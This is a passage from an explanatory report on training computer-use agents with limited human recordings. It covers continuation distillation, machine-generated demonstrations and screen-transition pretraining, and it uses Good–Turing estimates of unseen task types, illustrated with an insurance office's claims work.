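As with the kart and the simulated car, human recordings rarely show how to recover from a model's mistakes. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a way to fill this gap without asking a person for corrections:

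1. Run the model several times on each training task and let a program check which attempts succeeded.
2. Have a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, study the attempts and write a short guide to the task, covering a plan, the right buttons and menus, common traps and how to tell when the task is done.
3. Run the original model again without the guide for between 1 and 20 steps, so that it makes its usual mistakes.
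4. Give it the guide and let it finish from there.
5. If it succeeds, train it on the steps it took after receiving the guide, together with ordinary recordings.

The trained model no longer needs the guide. The researchers chose the first 20 steps because most failures began early. Typical mistakes included stopping before the task was finished, repeating an action that wasn't working and looking for a menu that didn't exist.

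On OSWorld-Verified, the method raised the success rates of three base models from just over 30% to more than 50%. The method resembles DAgger, except that a version of the model with more information serves as the expert.

The method needs a program that can check whether a task succeeded, and it can only teach tasks that the model can finish with the guide's help. The researchers built their training tasks to suit the way OSWorld-Verified works, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar software. The insurance office is fairly well placed to use the method because it can compare a model's entries with those its clerks made on past claims. It would still need a copy of each portal where the model could safely make mistakes.

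### Small sets of machine-made recordings

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, generated most of their recordings with existing AI models. They started with 168 successful runs that people had checked, and found points in each run where many tasks could begin, such as just after a settings window opens. A language model proposed new tasks from those points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried them out, and another model checked the results. This gave 1,777 recordings at $0.47 each, or about $835 in total.

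Wei and colleagues compared these with OpenCUA's human recordings from the same operating system and applications, training on 1,000 of one or the other. The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks completed.

| Base model | No training | Human recordings | Machine-made recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.5% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.9% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.8% | 16.4% | 20.6% |

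This result is striking because generated demonstrations were worth much less than human ones for the simulated nut-and-peg robot. Part of the generated demonstrations' advantage here probably comes from their setting, since they started from OSWorld's own computers and files, while the human ones were recorded on people's personal computers. Wei and colleagues removed the 168 starting tasks from the tests, but the remaining tasks still used familiar surroundings.

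The differences are also small. The test had 214 tasks, so the percentages in the last row amount to 35 and 44 successes, a difference that could easily be chance. But the machine-made recordings did better with all three models, which is more convincing than any single row.

Human recordings gave no benefit to Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest and strongest of the three models. This is another case where an estimate of the data required stops applying when the base model improves. A team that measured its learning curve on Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have planned for gains that the newer model did not show.

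A team that fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on only 300 machine-made recordings might also have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning hurts performance. The model's score fell from 16.8% to 13.1% after that training, then rose to 20.6% with 1,000 recordings. Wei and colleagues suggest that a little training disrupted the model's usual way of writing its actions, and that more training taught it the new format. That is plausible, although the drop was only eight tasks, so some of it may be noise.

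### Pretraining on screen changes

Every recording also contains many examples of how software responds to actions, such as a list opening after a click on an arrow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, split 18,000 of OpenCUA's Windows and Mac recordings into 320,000 such examples, each with a screenshot, an action and the next screenshot. They pretrained a model to predict the next screenshot from the first one and the action, and to predict the action from the two screenshots. Neither prediction requires knowing the person's goal.

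They then fine-tuned the model on complete recordings paired with their goals, and compared it with a model without the extra pretraining. The score is the share of single steps a model got right on 100 Windows and Mac tasks.

| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Without screen-change pretraining | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from Windows and Mac | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| 18,000 from Windows and Mac | 67.1% | 69.5% |
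| 5,000 from Ubuntu | 56.9% | 63.1% |

With the pretraining, 2,000 recordings did as well as 18,000 without it. But the 320,000 screen changes used in pretraining came from all 18,000 recordings, so people still had to make every one. The experiment therefore reduced the work of describing goals but not the work of recording.

Collecting screen changes automatically would bring the main saving, but Liu and colleagues leave that for later work. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think it could work. It found that a program choosing actions at random visited a much wider range of screens than leading AI models did, because the models tended to behave alike. Logs of ordinary office work, like Meta's, could also supply screen changes, because nobody would need to divide them into tasks.

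The ninefold figure is also sensitive to small errors in the scores because the learning curve is flat. Without the pretraining, nine times as many recordings added only 2.2 points. At that rate, an error of one point in either score would change the estimated saving in recordings by a factor of about 2.7.

It is also unclear how much a two-point gain in step accuracy improves completion of whole tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an untrained 72-billion-weight model got 67.0% of steps right but completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks within 15 steps. OpenAI's computer-use agent got 73.1% of steps right and completed 26.0% of tasks. The two tests use different operating systems, which may explain some of the mismatch, but a small difference in step accuracy can accompany a large difference in task completion.

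### How much of a job the recordings cover

All of these scores come from tasks that researchers chose. A company that wants a model to do a clerk's whole job also needs to know how much of the job its recordings have missed. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives an answer from the recordings alone:

share of future tasks that are of an unseen kind ≈ N₁/N

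Here N is the number of recorded tasks and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 300 of 1,000 recorded tasks are each the only one of their kind, about 30% of future tasks will be of a kind nobody has recorded.

If 300 of 1,000 recordings each show a kind of task that appears only once, the next task to arrive has about a 30% chance of being a new kind. This is because the next task is in the same position as a recording removed from the set and compared with the other 999, and 300 of the 1,000 recordings would have no match. If the recordings were chosen at random from the work, the typical error of this estimate is at most about three percentage points.

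Suppose the model completes 95% of tasks of a familiar kind and 20% of the rest. Its overall success rate is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5%

Even if the model became perfect at the familiar tasks, the rate would rise only to 76%. To raise it much further, the company has to record new kinds of task or use a model that does better on unfamiliar ones.

Forecasting how many recordings would cut the unseen share from 30% to 5% requires an assumption about the rarest tasks. Suppose the 1,000 recordings contain 500 kinds of task, 300 of which (60%) appear only once. In many collections with a long tail of rare items, such as the words in a large body of text, that proportion stays roughly constant as the collection grows. If it does here, the number of kinds grows in proportion to n^0.6, where n is the number of recordings, and the unseen share falls in proportion to n^(−0.4). The sixfold cut would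 then take 6^(1/0.4), or about 88, times as many recordings, which is about 88,000.

This is another power law extended far beyond the data, and it can fail in the same ways as the others. Statisticians can predict the number of new kinds without assuming a particular curve, but the standard method, which Good developed with George Toulmin, becomes unstable when the new batch is larger than the original one. With 1,000 recordings, it can dependably predict how many new kinds will appear in about the next 1,000.

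The recordings must also be a fair sample of the job. OpenCUA's recordings don't represent ordinary work, because the team encouraged complicated tasks and limited how often demonstrators could choose each application. Logging people's normal work, as Meta did, comes closer to a fair sample. But if employees pause the software whenever they handle something sensitive, those tasks will be missing from the log, and the omission won't be visible in the estimate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias, since people who understood the privacy risks could decline to take part.

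Deciding what counts as a kind of task takes some judgement. If every small variation counts separately, almost every recording will be the only example of its kind. It is more useful to group two tasks together if a model that has learned one can do the other, though the grouping can then change with the model. The tasks also change over time. *ScaleCUA* warns that recordings may become obsolete as software and websites are updated, so processing a familiar type of claim can become a new task when an insurer redesigns its portal.

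The insurance office could try this on its 200 recordings in an afternoon by sorting them by portal and type of claim. Suppose 24 of the recordings are the only ones of their kind. Then about 12% of future claims will be of a kind the model has never seen, and if it gets half of those wrong, they alone will produce an error rate of 6%, above the office's 5% target. With only 200 recordings, the 12% could be off by several points, but the office would still have reason to look for unusual claims to record before making thousands more recordings of the common ones.
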